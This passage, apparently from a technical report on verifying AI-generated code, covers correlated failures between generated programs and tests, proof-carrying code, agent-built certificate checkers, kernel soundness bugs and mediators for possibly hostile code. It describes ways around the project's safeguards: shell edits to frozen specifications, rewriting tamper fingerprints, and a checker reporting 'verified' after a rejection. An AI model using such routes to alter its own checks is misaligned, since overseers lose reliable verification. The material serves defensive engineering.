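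### Less than half of the possible gain

Nogueira and colleagues ran a much larger study, with 224 programming-contest problems, twelve models, five languages and three styles of prompt. They left out problems that nearly every model solved or nearly every model failed. They also discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, a filter much like the acceptance cases in the missile experiments. This removed about 41 per cent of the programs. Another 40 per cent were fully correct, and the remaining 19 per cent passed the basic tests but failed another test.

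They then asked how much of the benefit of voting survives when failures overlap. The measure, which they call redundancy effectiveness, divides the actual gain from a vote by the gain that the same programs would have had if they failed independently:

effectiveness = (reliability with the vote − average reliability alone) / (reliability if independent − average reliability alone)

An effectiveness of 1 means that voting gave all the improvement that independent failures would allow, and 0 means that it gave none. On average, a single program was fully correct 88 per cent of the time. A vote of three raised this to 90 per cent and a vote of five to 91 per cent. If the failures had been independent, a vote of five would have reached roughly 95 per cent. The effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five.

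| What the programs in a group share | Effectiveness, three programs | Effectiveness, five programs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Different models | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same language | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Different languages | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Same style of prompt | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| Different styles of prompt | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Changing the model helped most, while changing the prompt did very little, even though one of the three prompt styles was a request for unconventional solutions. So an agent that prompts its own model for "another, different" implementation gets about a quarter of the benefit of an independent one. The overlap was worse on boundary cases, such as inputs of the largest permitted size, where a second opinion would be most useful.

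The choice of models also mattered a good deal. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash overlapped least, and their groups reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three programs and 0.69 with five. Some pairs of weak models gained almost nothing, and for one pair a vote of five programs did worse than a single program. Even the most reliable mixed pair, GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-OSS, was correct 97 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for GPT-OSS alone. A team that can make only one improvement should probably switch to the best single model before adding a second.

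Differences in behaviour can be misleading too. Nogueira and colleagues examined roughly 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most of them had made the same error. They relied on overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged in it.

There are two reasons not to treat 0.44 as a constant. The calculation assumes that every test is equally hard, so part of the shortfall comes from tests that any programmer would find hard. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect, which is real and which no choice of models can fully remove. The twelve models also didn't include the largest systems of 2026. On the other hand, contest problems have precise statements and a single correct behaviour. Most software is specified less precisely, which gives separate programmers more room to make the same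 wrong guess.

### Comparing programs is not the same as checking one

Both experiments compare programs with programs, so they apply directly when the verifier is a second program and a pass means that the two results agree. In the missile experiment, if eighteen programs shared the circle fault, a second program chosen at random to check one of them would have missed the fault about 36 per cent of the time (17 of the other 47 programs).

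Most generated verifiers are test suites, though, and writing a test differs from writing the program. A tester can check that a refund never exceeds the payment without knowing how to compute the refund, so it may catch a fault that it would have made as the programmer. It can also miss faults that it would never have made, because it didn't think of the relevant input. Measuring how often two programs share faults reveals little about either possibility, so the question needs experiments on verifiers.

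Sion and April ran an experiment and registered its two main hypotheses in advance. As described earlier, the model that wrote the three small services (Claude Sonnet 5.5) introduced no faults of its own, and its tests caught about 85 per cent of the 46 seeded faults. They compared those tests with tests written by the same model in a fresh context and by GPT-5.5, a model from another provider. Some verifiers worked from the specification alone, some from the specification and the code together, and some from the specification first and then from both.

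| Who wrote the tests, and from what | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The builder, alongside its own code | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification and code | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% |
| Same model, fresh context, specification first and then code | 92.9% | 100% | 93.3% | 95.4% |
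| Other provider, specification first and then code | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% |

The fresh two-stage verifier missed under 5 per cent of the seeded faults, compared with about 15 per cent for the builder's own tests. Its advantage came from a small number of subtle faults. One involved payment keys, which let the service recognise a repeated request and avoid charging the customer twice. The specification ties each key to the user, but the seeded fault tied it to the login session, so someone who logged in again and retried a payment would pay twice. The builder's tests never detected this fault or a similar one in five runs each, while the fresh verifier detected them in six of the ten cases.

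The builder's tests and the two-stage verifier's tests did equally well on 34 of the 46 faults. Of the other twelve, the fresh verifier did better on eleven and the builder on one. This difference is statistically significant (p = 0.006 after correction for testing two hypotheses), but it rests on only twelve faults, none of them from the loans service. In that service, the builder and all the fresh verifiers from the same model caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. They all missed the fifteenth, which the other provider's model never detected either. Because the builder and the verifiers all caught so many of the faults, the experiment had little room to show an improvement, and a harder set of faults might have shown a larger one.

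The defect in the test-running program had little effect on these results. Sion and April had already excluded tests that failed on the correct reference program, so the defect removed some of the fresh verifiers' tests and could only make those verifiers look worse. When they fixed the defect and rescored the same tests, the comparison with the builder went from 11–1 to 11–0.

It is less clear that the fresh context caused the gain, because the two-stage verifier also did more work. In its second stage, it received up to six deliberately broken versions of the program that its tests had missed, and could write new tests to catch them. The builder had no such help. The verifier that saw only the specification is a fairer comparison, and its advantage was about half as large. The earlier experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues isolates the effect of context better, since they changed only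 what the model could see. A new session raised detection of those hard faults from about 14 to 25 per cent, which still left three quarters undetected.

GPT-5.5 did worse than the same-model verifier, although it came from another provider and should have added independence. The same-model verifier did better on thirteen faults and GPT-5.5 on none. This doesn't show that a second provider is useless, because Sion and April compared only one pair of models. GPT-5.5 may have been a weaker tester on these services, and it used about 70,000 tokens per run, compared with 126,000 for the same-model verifier. A difference in skill or effort could hide any benefit from different blind spots. The builder also made no mistakes that its own model might then have overlooked, so this benefit had no chance to appear.

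The separate checks also produced false alarms. Even with the defect repaired, a rule that blocked any program failing one of the two-stage verifier's tests would have blocked a correct program in 8 of the 15 runs. Many of these tests required behaviour that the specification leaves open. Separate contexts will sometimes interpret a vague sentence differently, and such a disagreement points to a problem in the specification more than in the code.

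### A tester that cannot see the code

That experiment lacked a builder that makes mistakes. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) included many such builders. Its 17 tasks come from finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how a structure bends or vibrates by dividing it into many small pieces. A program for this can run smoothly and produce plausible numbers that are wrong.

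Six models worked on the tasks as agents that could run, test and revise code before submitting it. They submitted 926 programs, of which 249 failed the independent evaluation. The agents had done some checking of their own in all 249 cases. In 71 of these (28.5 per cent), the checks shared an error or an unexamined assumption with the program. On one task, for example, the model Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to work out the expected results for its tests. The program passed these tests but failed four of the five independent checks.

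Insufficient checking was more common than shared error. In 182 cases the tests left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs, and in 175 they relied on general properties, such as the symmetry of a matrix, that a wrong program can also have. A case could fall into several categories. The classification is somewhat uncertain, because language models did the sorting and the first three judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 cases. Still, it suggests that even without shared misreadings, many faults would escape because the tests check too little.

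Hamdi and colleagues then separated the two jobs, with one model writing the program and a model from another company testing it. The models were Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and each was tried in both roles. The tester worked from the specification and could run the compiled program, but it couldn't read the source code or the coder's conversation. It kept its tests from one version to the next, and only it could approve a submission.

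In one run, Fable's first program matched a known exact solution to about ten decimal places. A coder testing its own work could reasonably have stopped there. Astra tried other loads and other divisions of the structure, found failures, and described them to Fable. Fable's correction exposed another error. When Astra shifted the whole boundary by the same amount, an interior point moved wrongly. The third version passed all 27 of Astra's checks and the independent evaluation.

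With Astra as the coder, 92.9 per cent of the programs were correct, the highest rate of any arrangement in the experiment. With Fable as the coder, 88.2 per cent were. When each model worked alone, writing each program in a single attempt without running it, Astra got 82.4 per cent right and Fable 87.1 per cent. But this comparison mixes the effect of a separate tester with the effect of being able to run code. Claude Opus 5 improved from 78.8 to 85.9 per cent when it could run code and test its own work. Hamdi and colleagues didn't try Astra or Fable in that setting, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from having a separate tester.

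The results for individual tasks reveal more than the averages. On two tasks, nearly every model failed when it worked alone. One requires the mathematical functions that describe a particular triangular element, and the other requires a complete plate-bending calculation without ready-made parts. The table combines the figures for both models.

| Correct programs by Fable and Astra | Working alone, one attempt | With the other model as tester |
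|---|---|---|
| The two hardest tasks | 5 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| The other fifteen tasks | 139 of 150 | 149 of 150 |

The tester and the chance to run code removed ten of the eleven errors on the fifteen easier tasks, but did not reduce the total number of errors on the two hardest. A tester had approved all sixteen wrong programs that the pairs submitted, and fifteen of those were for the two hardest tasks. The numbers are small, but the verifier missed faults mainly on the tasks where the generator made them, which is the pattern that produces a positive covariance. This happened even though the two models came from different companies and the tester never saw the code.

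### Choosing a second model

The fact that a verifier comes from a different company than the generator is weak evidence that the two are independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how far language models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. It found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. If that trend continues, replacing a verifier with a newer and better one could lower its overall miss rate but make its mistakes overlap more with the generator's.

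Nogueira and colleagues found that their stronger models overlapped less with the rest than their weaker ones did, which seems to point the other way. The two results don't necessarily conflict. Several of the twelve models were small, and these tended to make the same elementary errors, such as using a method too slow for large inputs. The strongest models avoided those errors, so they would look distinctive in that group. That is a separate question from whether two strong models resemble each other, which is what matters for a team choosing between the leading systems.

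Models' skill at testing also varies widely and does not track their skill at programming. Hamdi and colleagues had 15 models write tests without running them, and counted a test as successful if it accepted the correct program and rejected the planted faulty ones. Fable was the best programmer, but only 49.9 per cent of its tests succeeded, compared with 82.6 per cent of Astra's. GPT-5.6 Luna wrote correct programs only 54.1 per cent of the time but ranked third at testing. OpenAI's models took the first three places in testing, which is another reason not to generalise Sion and April's result to all of their provider's models.

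A team would do better to pick its verifier by testing each candidate on the generator's own faults, with separate figures for hard and easy tasks. Even without such measurements, mixing models is better on average than using one model for every role. Forced diversity in Littlewood and Miller's sense would go further by requiring different methods. For example, one verifier might use an exact solution for simple cases while another checks physical laws. Ron and colleagues note that their own experiment varied the agent system, the model and the language but didn't make the agents solve the problem in different ways. None of these experiments shows an agent and its verifier failing together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

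### What separation leaves in place

Giving a fresh context the specification but not the code has the best support of these steps and takes the least extra work, only one more session. Using a different model can help further if that model is a good tester, and requiring two programs to agree will catch most faults that only one of them has. These steps reduce the miss rate, and they may be enough for work that is easy to undo.

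Fresh contexts, different models and voting help much less with faults on hard tasks, which already made up most of the faults that escaped. In the invented case of 100,000 programs, a program that passed had a 4.1 per cent chance of being faulty. Suppose a separate verifier cuts the miss rate from 5 to 1 per cent on easy tasks and from 80 to 70 per cent on hard ones. Escaped faults on the easy tasks fall from 45 to 9, but 3,500 still escape on the hard ones. A program that passes now has a 3.6 per cent chance of being faulty, well above the company's 1 per cent limit. To get below that limit, the verifier would have to miss fewer than about one in five of the faults on hard tasks.

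Separation also does nothing to correct a shared specification, and all the programs and tests in these experiments came from the same one. In the customer-records case, a tester in a new session, built on another company's model, would receive the same instruction about inactive customers. It might flag the meaning of activity as an open question, since Sion and April's specification-first verifiers raised at least one such question in 91 per cent of their runs. It might instead take "inactive" to mean not logging in, as the agent did, because that is the usual meaning. Customer C's record would then pass a check that was separate in context, model and provider, unless someone had also given the tester the company's rule about standing orders.

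## Trusting a generated verifier because a fixed proof kernel has checked it

A separate verifier misses fewer faults but still misses some, mostly on hard tasks. If the verifier were proved sound, its miss rate t(x) for faults against the specification would be zero on every task, so the escape rate E[b·t] would also be zero, whatever the generator and the verifier have in common.

This holds even for a verifier that an agent wrote in the same session as the program. Its origin was a reason for doubt because nobody knew whether it was sound, and a proof of soundness removes that doubt. The agent can write the proof too, as long as something it didn't write checks it. Proof assistants, which are programs for writing machine-checkable proofs, do this with a proof kernel, a small fixed program that checks every step of a proof against the rules of a logic. The kernel applies the same rules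 regardless of who or what wrote the proof and how many attempts it took.

### Code that arrives with a proof

In the 1990s, computer scientists applied this idea to untrusted programs. Operating systems let applications install packet filters, small programs that select the network traffic the application needs. A filter runs fastest inside the core of the operating system, where one bad memory access can crash the machine. In *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, Necula and Lee (1996) proposed that untrusted code come with a formal proof that it satisfies the operating system's safety policy. The system checks the proof before it runs the code, so it needs no checks while the code runs.

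Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) sets out the general method. The code consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy in a formal logic. A simple procedure computes a formula, called the verification condition, from the program's instructions. A proof of this formula shows that the program obeys the policy. The code producer computes the formula, proves it, and sends the program and the proof together. The consumer recomputes the formula from the program it received and checks that the proof establishes that formula.

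Computing the formula a second time protects against tampering. If someone changes the program in transit, the formula usually changes and the old proof fails. In the few cases where the proof is still valid, the changed program also obeys the policy. The consumer therefore doesn't need to know who wrote the program, but does have to trust the policy, the procedure that computes the formula and the proof checker. According to Necula, a naive implementation of the checker's rules takes only a couple of pages of code.

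A short proof can cover an unlimited number of runs because it uses invariants. In the usual pattern, which Kang and Kim (2026) describe in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, an invariant is a property of the program's state that holds at the start, that every step preserves, and that rules out a violation. A prover can establish these three facts from the code without running it, and together they cover every input and any number of steps. In Necula's main example, an assembly routine adds up the numbers in a list, and its loop invariant is that one register holds a valid list and another holds an integer. Finding invariants can be very hard, so Necula leaves that to the producer. Given the invariants, the consumer can compute the formula in one pass through the program.

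Checking a proof is easier than finding one because a checker only applies a rule to each step and stops at the end of the proof, while a search has to choose what to try next and may never end. Kang and Kim prove that with a sound checker, every proof that passes is correct, but whatever rule the search uses for stopping, it will stop without a proof on infinitely many statements that have one. This holds for any program that proposes candidates, even a model trained on every proof ever written. A proof-based verifier will therefore reject some good programs, which wastes time but doesn't let any faults through.

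### A certificate small enough to check by hand

Proof checking also works for the automatic solvers that many security analyses depend on. A SAT solver decides whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. An analyst might encode the question "is there an attack?" as such a formula. If the solver finds values that make the formula true, anyone can check them by substituting them in. An answer of "unsatisfiable", which leads people to conclude that they are safe, comes with no values to check. Some solvers can support that answer with a certificate, a record of reasoning that a small checker can confirm, so nobody has to trust the solver.

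*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (Philipp, 2026) gives a small example in LRAT, a certificate format for SAT solvers. The formula has two variables and four clauses, all of which must be true. The certificate adds two more clauses, each with a hint that lists, in order, the earlier clauses to use.

| Number | Clause | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x or y | given |
| 2 | x or not y | given |
| 3 | not x or y | given |
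| 4 | not x or not y | given |
| 5 | x | 1, 2 |
| 6 | the empty clause | 5, 3, 4 |

To check clause 5, the checker assumes the opposite, that x is false. Clause 1 can then be true only if y is true. But then both parts of clause 2, x and "not y", are false. This is a contradiction, so x must be true and the checker accepts clause 5.

Clause 6 is the empty clause, which can never be true. It has no parts, so this time there is nothing to assume. Clause 5 makes x true, clause 3 then makes y true, and together these make both parts of clause 4 false. The formula made up of the four original clauses is therefore unsatisfiable.

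The checker follows the same procedure with 300 variables as with two, because the hints make a search unnecessary. Trying every assignment is feasible with two variables, which have only four, but not with 300, which have about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Philipp's tests included certificates of up to 4.6 gigabytes.

Proof checkers can themselves accept invalid proofs. For example, lrat-check, part of the proof-checking package drat-trim, accepted an empty clause with no hints. It therefore accepted a proof that the clauses "x₁ or x₂" and "not x₁ or x₂" contradict each other, although both are true whenever x₂ is true.

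### Checkers written by agents

Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, build a set of certificate checkers in which no part is trustworthy by default. The agents wrote every theory, proof and line of code. A person decided what to build and reviewed the specifications, but nobody reviewed the generated code or proofs.

For each certificate format, agents first write a theory in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL that contains the specification, the checking rules and a proof that whatever the rules accept is true. Isabelle's kernel checks the proof, and its code generator turns the rules into a program, the reference checker. Separate agents then write a faster checker in the programming language Rust. They verify it with Verus, an existing verifier for Rust programs, against a line-by-line copy of the Isabelle definitions. Most formats have both checkers, but the format for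 machine arithmetic has only the Isabelle version.

The agents that write a checker may not change its specification. A person first checks that the specification matches what was intended, while reviewing agents look for counterexamples, which become tests. The specification is then frozen, and the environment rejects edits to it. A manifest lists everything users still have to trust, such as compilers, the programs that read input files, and any step a proof assumes.

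This greatly reduces what a person has to read. The Rust code for LRAT is 7,677 lines long, but its specification is 26 lines of Isabelle and a 276-line copy in Verus. Over all formats, about 5,100 lines of specification cover some 132,000 lines of generated Isabelle and Rust. The programs that read input files are an exception, because users have to trust several of them and no person has read any. For these, Philipp relies on second implementations and heavy testing.

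The main test used Verus itself. Verus turns a Rust program and its specification into queries for z3, an SMT solver, which is a SAT solver extended to arithmetic and other theories. It accepts the program if z3 returns "unsatisfiable" for every query. Philipp's agents extended z3 to write certificates, and the checkers certified all 3,726 queries from 20 Rust packages. A second program confirmed that each query matched Verus's last intermediate form of the problem. Three of the packages were the new Rust checkers. The other seventeen were examples from Philipp's own tutorial or programs that an agent had written to explore Verus's features, so the result doesn't predict how well the method would work on other people's code.

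The other large test used clingo, a solver for answer-set programming, in which users write rules and the solver looks for solutions that obey them. Clingo accepted the request to write a proof in 15,693 runs, and both checkers accepted the proof in 15,662 of them.

Comparing the new checkers with existing tools exposed soundness defects in three other proof checkers and five solvers. One checker read the number −010 in base eight, as −8, and so found a contradiction between two clauses that had no variable in common. The solver clasp, a component of clingo, reported a solution as optimal when it could find a better one under different settings. Sundance, a new SMT solver, ignored the commands that withdraw an assumption, and so produced a valid proof for a different problem from the one it was given. Philipp's own LRAT checker correctly accepted that proof, which did refute the formula Sundance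 had written. A certificate is only useful if the checker reads the original problem directly. Some of the defective tools had been in use for years, so a long record of use, which IEEE 1012 accepts in place of a test, did not guarantee soundness either.

### What the agents' own checks had passed

The program that compares Verus's queries with their intended meaning relies on a formal account of that meaning. Philipp writes that this account failed four of six independent reviews, while the program reported full success every time. In the fourth review, a reviewer constructed a complete exploit. Two components split a specially written symbol into different parts, so the system reported a false query as both valid and certified.

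The agents' tests for another component, which reads problems in machine arithmetic, looked good but missed 15 of the 18 errors a reviewer planted in that component. Three of the 15 could have led to false certificates, including one that swapped "greater than" with "greater than or equal". The agents then wrote 101 more tests, which catch all 18 errors.

Verus also accepted a version of a checker that printed "verified" whenever it rejected a certificate. The proof covered the decision but not the line of code that reported it. Philipp fixed this by making the soundness claim a precondition of the function that prints "verified", so Verus no longer accepts a program that calls that function after rejecting a certificate.

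Philipp later planted defects deliberately to see which barriers would stop them. The verified LRAT checker rejected all five false certificates, and the check on Verus's queries stopped all 39 attacks on it. The tools that enforced the rules of the project did worse, with six gaps:

- The protection of frozen specifications covered editing programs but not ordinary shell commands.
- The scan for steps that a proof takes for granted skipped some file types.
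- The same scan missed a marker that someone had split over two lines.
- Nothing detected empty or meaningless tests, and all seven planted examples passed.
- No rule required the check on Verus's queries to run at all.
- A change inside the trusted printing function could make the program report "verified" for a rejected proof.

Philipp fixed all six and repeated the attacks, which then failed. But the protective tools still run under the same user account as the agents. For example, an agent that used a Python script to write to a protected file could also update the fingerprint meant to reveal the change. The kernel-checked part held up well, but the ordinary code around it did not. In the terms of IEEE 1012, a sound checker serves much of the purpose of technical independence, but managerial independence still requires someone to keep the builder from changing the checker and its rules.

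### A circle, and what breaks it

The fast checkers depend on Verus, Verus depends on z3, and the fast checkers help to certify z3's answers. This includes the answers that Verus used to verify the fast checkers themselves. For the SMT checker, the chain of reasons seems to run like this:

fast checker is sound ← Verus's verification ← z3's answers ← fast checker accepts their certificates

If the fast checker had a bug that made it accept every certificate, it would also accept the certificates for its own verification, so its acceptance of them is no reason to believe it is sound. If this were the only chain of verification, the construction would give no reason to trust the checker.

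Philipp's system has another chain, because a query counts as certified only if the reference checker accepts it too:

fast checker is sound ← Verus's verification ← z3's answers ← reference checker accepts their certificates ← Isabelle's kernel

The reference checker doesn't depend on Verus or z3. Isabelle's kernel checked its soundness proof, and Isabelle generated its code. Anyone who doubts the fast checker can ignore its verdicts and still rely on the reference checker to support z3's answers. The separate Isabelle checker handles the few queries about machine arithmetic, with the same effect. So although there is a circle in how the tools run, the justification for z3's answers doesn't depend on it.

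Certifying z3's answers shows that the queries are unsatisfiable, but not that Verus translated the Rust program into those queries correctly. Philipp knows of three bugs in the version of Verus that the project uses, each of which lets an ordinary program pass with a false claim attached. In those cases z3's answer is correct and the certificate is valid, but the translation is wrong. According to Philipp, the new checkers don't use the language features that trigger these bugs. The reference checker doesn't involve Verus, so it also protects users, but only if they run it. On the largest answer-set proof it takes 30 to 45 times as long as the fast checker, so a team in a hurry would be tempted to skip it.

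The two checkers are written in different languages, but they are also not fully independent, because the agents that wrote the Rust versions had read the Isabelle theories and nearly all the agents used the same model. This matters little for the proofs, because different tools check them. Philipp acknowledges that it matters more for the specifications, the trusted programs that read input, and the reviews, where a mistake shared by both sides can go undetected.

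### Why a verifier cannot vouch for itself

The faulty checker in this example shows why a verifier's approval of itself is not evidence that it is sound. A verifier that accepts everything will accept a proof of its own soundness, just as a sound verifier will accept a correct one. If acceptance is equally likely in both cases, it doesn't help distinguish them, and only a rejection would be informative.

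A cleverer attempt would have the verifier's logic prove that the logic itself is reliable. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem limits this. Let F be a formal system whose axioms a program can list, and in which one can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic. Let Con(F) be the standard arithmetical formula stating that F contains no proof of a contradiction. The theorem is:

if F is consistent, then F does not prove Con(F).

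The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* points out that the second incompleteness theorem is about provability within a particular system. An inconsistent system proves every statement, including the statement of its own consistency. A proof of Con(F) inside F would show that F is inconsistent, because a consistent F cannot contain one.

The theorem doesn't prevent F from proving useful things about other verifiers. Isabelle can prove an LRAT checker sound, because that is a statement about clauses, not about Isabelle's own consistency. A stronger system can also prove that F is consistent, but then that system's consistency is in question. At some point people have to accept a system for other reasons, such as decades of mathematical work that has turned up no contradiction.

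Consistency is enough to rule out false proofs of the statements Kang and Kim consider, which say that a program never does something forbidden, for any input and any number of steps. Suppose a system T proves such a statement, but it is false. Then on some input the program does the forbidden thing after, say, 5,000 steps. If T includes basic arithmetic, it can prove the result of any finite run, including this one. T would then prove both the statement and its opposite, so it would be inconsistent.

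Kang and Kim separate this from the question of whether the kernel correctly implements T. Even if the logic is consistent, the kernel may contain a bug that makes it accept something that isn't a proof. In practice this second problem has been much more common.

### Bugs in kernels

In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a false refutation of the Collatz conjecture, a famous problem about whole numbers. The proof was accepted by Lean, a widely used proof assistant, and by nanoda, a separate kernel for Lean that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. The *postmortem for lean kernel soundness bug 14576* explains that Lean's kernel failed to check certain parameters in nested type definitions, while an unrelated bug in a week-old version of nanoda made it accept the same proof.

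The Lean (2026) release notes state that nanoda never had the Lean bug, but that a single proof can exploit unrelated bugs in both kernels. The students' missile programs failed together because some parts of the problem were hard for everyone, whereas the two kernels had different faults and somebody built an input that triggered both. Two independent kernels protect well against accidental errors, because a random mistake in a proof is very unlikely to trigger two unrelated bugs at once, but they protect less well against anyone who searches for a proof that passes.

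AI makes that search cheaper. Patrick Hulin found another bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to the notes that Lean (2026) published on 22 July. Kang and Kim report that a later release fixed three more soundness problems, which OpenAI had found through adversarial testing with AI. Isabelle, on which Philipp's system rests, has had soundness bugs too, as its creator Lawrence Paulson writes in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*

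Despite these cases, kernels are still more trustworthy than one-off verifiers, and they get public testing and fixes that a verifier made for one task does not. The Collatz bug could be triggered only by sending a specially made definition straight to the kernel, because Lean's normal input stage rejects it. Lean's developers published a fix that benefits everyone who uses the kernel. Several independent kernels now exist, and Lean (2026) runs a public site where anyone can submit another, so that disagreements between them expose bugs.

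The software around a kernel can undermine it as well. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean marking a nonsensical proof as correct because of a fault in a low-level function for cutting up text, not in the kernel's logic. Users can also enlarge the trusted base without meaning to by using Lean's `native_decide` command, which runs compiled code and takes the result as proven. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), this extends trust from the kernel to the entire compiler, where known bugs have led to proofs of false statements. Someone who accepts a generated proof should therefore check which axioms and commands it uses.

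### The compiler beneath the proof

A kernel is a program, and a compiler has translated its source code into the instructions that the machine runs. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Thompson (1984) showed how a compiler can produce instructions that don't match the source code. Thompson first changed a compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson also made the compiler insert both changes into the new compiler whenever it compiled its own source code.

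Thompson then compiled this version once and removed both changes from the source, but the installed compiler put them back every time someone used it to build a new compiler. Reading the source would not reveal them, and Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." A proof about the source would not reveal them either, and the same trick could make a proof kernel accept one chosen false theorem.

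Wheeler describes a test for this attack in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling (DDC)*. In the simplest case, someone has a compiler A, which was used to build itself, and the source code A supposedly came from. The test needs a second compiler, T, from elsewhere.

1. Compile A's source with T. The result, call it A1, will differ from A byte for byte, because T generates different instructions. But it should behave like A, because it comes from the same source.
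2. Compile A's source again, this time with A1. Call the result A2.
3. Compare A2 with A. If the source is honest about A, both came from the same source through compilers that behave identically, so they should match exactly.

If A contains Thompson's changes, T will not have put them into A1, so they will be missing from A2, and A2 will differ from A. The method requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. Wheeler proved that the test works under stated assumptions and applied it to four compilers, including the large industrial compiler GCC and a small compiler with a deliberate backdoor.

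T may have bugs and may even be malicious, as long as it contains no change that affects this compilation. This requirement is weaker than the independence required for a vote between programs. Although two teams can easily make the same mistake about an angle, they won't accidentally write the same self-copying backdoor. The defender can also choose T after the attack, so the attacker can't prepare for it. Kumar, by contrast, could study both Lean kernels before writing the proof.

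A match shows only that the source and the compiled program correspond, and somebody still has to read the source. In a related check in Philipp's system, a separate agent rebuilds the programs and compares them bit for bit with the originals. That catches a swapped file, but a rebuild with the same corrupted compiler would reproduce the backdoor and match. Philipp lists the compilers among what users must trust. The reference checkers and the fast checkers use different compilers, so a single bad compiler would affect only one of the two.

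### What could run during a task

Much of this work is too slow, or needs too much human judgement, to be done while an agent waits to run a program, but some of it is fast enough.

| Step | During the task? |
|---|---|
| Write the specification and review it | No, because people have to decide whether it expresses what they need |
| Test the compilers, and compare kernels with one another | No, but once per release is enough |
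| Write a program and look for a proof | Yes, though the search may fail |
| Check the proof or certificate | Yes, often within seconds |
| Write a new verifier and prove it sound | Only if the statement to be proved already exists |

Necula checked proofs for small routines in milliseconds on a 1990s workstation. On Philipp's laptop, Verus took 21 seconds to verify the seventeen small example packages, and certifying its solver queries took another 26 seconds. On the largest job, Verus spent more than 21 minutes on the SMT checker alone. An agent could reasonably prove and check a short program during a live task, but it would have to prepare anything as large as that job beforehand. If the agent finds no proof in time, the program doesn't run, and the agent can try a simpler program or ask a person.

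The last row of the table covers a verifier that an agent generates at runtime. Suppose the company in the customer-records case had written down, before the task, the theorem that any checker must satisfy: if the checker accepts a list of deletions, no customer on the list has been active in the past 90 days, with activity defined as a login or a standing order. An agent could then write a new checker for each database, prove the theorem for it, and use it once a kernel had accepted the proof. Nobody would need to read the checker's code, and it wouldn't matter that the same session had produced the deletion program. But if the agent also wrote the theorem and defined activity as a login only, the kernel would also accept a proof of that theorem, and the company would still lose Customer C's record.

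## Letting generated code propose actions but not carry them out

Even a proof checked by a proof kernel only describes a program before it runs. If the program that runs differs from the one described, it may irreversibly delete a record or send a payment before anyone notices.

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that no existing operating system abstraction marks an operation as irreversible or requires extra authorisation for it, although agents now send emails, move money and delete production records. Hu and colleagues propose letting the generated code plan actions but not carry them out. Only a fixed, handwritten component, the mediator, can carry out an action, and it first checks each one against the specification.

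### Why not rely on a proof

Hu and colleagues assume that a compromised provider, poisoned training data or injected instructions may have made the generator hostile. Its code may hide a harmful action in a branch that no test reaches, and may return false answers to any query.

In that setting, they argue, a proof ensures safety only under four assumptions. The generator must supply a checkable proof for every new version, the model of the machine must be complete, the tools that turn the proved program into machine code must be correct, and the code that runs must be the code that was proved. If the first assumption fails, no harm results, because the system can refuse a program that has no proof. The other three can fail silently, as in the Verus bugs described earlier, where a valid certificate accompanied a wrong translation.

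A mediator has an advantage over proofs when a model rewrites the program. Each new version would need a new proof, but the mediator checks actions against a specification that hasn't changed, so the new version needs no fresh approval and gains no new permissions. Using a mediator doesn't necessarily leave less to trust, since people have to trust its code, its rules and its compiler. A system verified all the way down to a trusted model of the machine would not need a mediator.

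### A disk driver without access to the disk

Their example is a device driver, the program an operating system's kernel uses to operate a device such as a disk. When the kernel requests a write, the mediator keeps the request and a short specification of what a correct command looks like.

| Part of the command | What the mediator accepts |
|---|---|
| Operation | A write, as requested |
| First block on the disk | The block in the kernel's request |
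| Length | The length in the kernel's request |
| Memory to copy from | The buffer in the kernel's request |
| Slot in the device's queue | Any free slot, at the driver's choice |

The generated driver runs in isolation and can reach the kernel and the disk only through the mediator. A write then takes four steps.

1. **Observe.** The driver asks for the information it is allowed to see, namely the free slots and the memory the disk may use. The reply includes a token that the driver can't forge, tied to this request and this version of the information, with an expiry time.
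2. **Propose.** The driver submits one command with its token.
3. **Validate.** The mediator takes a lock so that no other command can intervene, checks that the token is still current, and compares every field with the specification. It uses up the token whether or not it accepts the command, so submitting the same command twice can't produce two writes.
4. **Commit.** The mediator sends the command to the disk itself and reads the reply. The specification lists three possible outcomes (success, an error that leaves the disk unchanged, and a partial write) and says how to record each. The mediator reports the result to the kernel, so the driver can't misreport it.

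Suppose the kernel requests a write of eight blocks starting at block 100, but the driver proposes to start at block 200. The mediator compares the two addresses and rejects the write before it reaches the disk. Without this check, the driver would have overwritten blocks 200 to 207, and regenerating the driver could not have restored the data.

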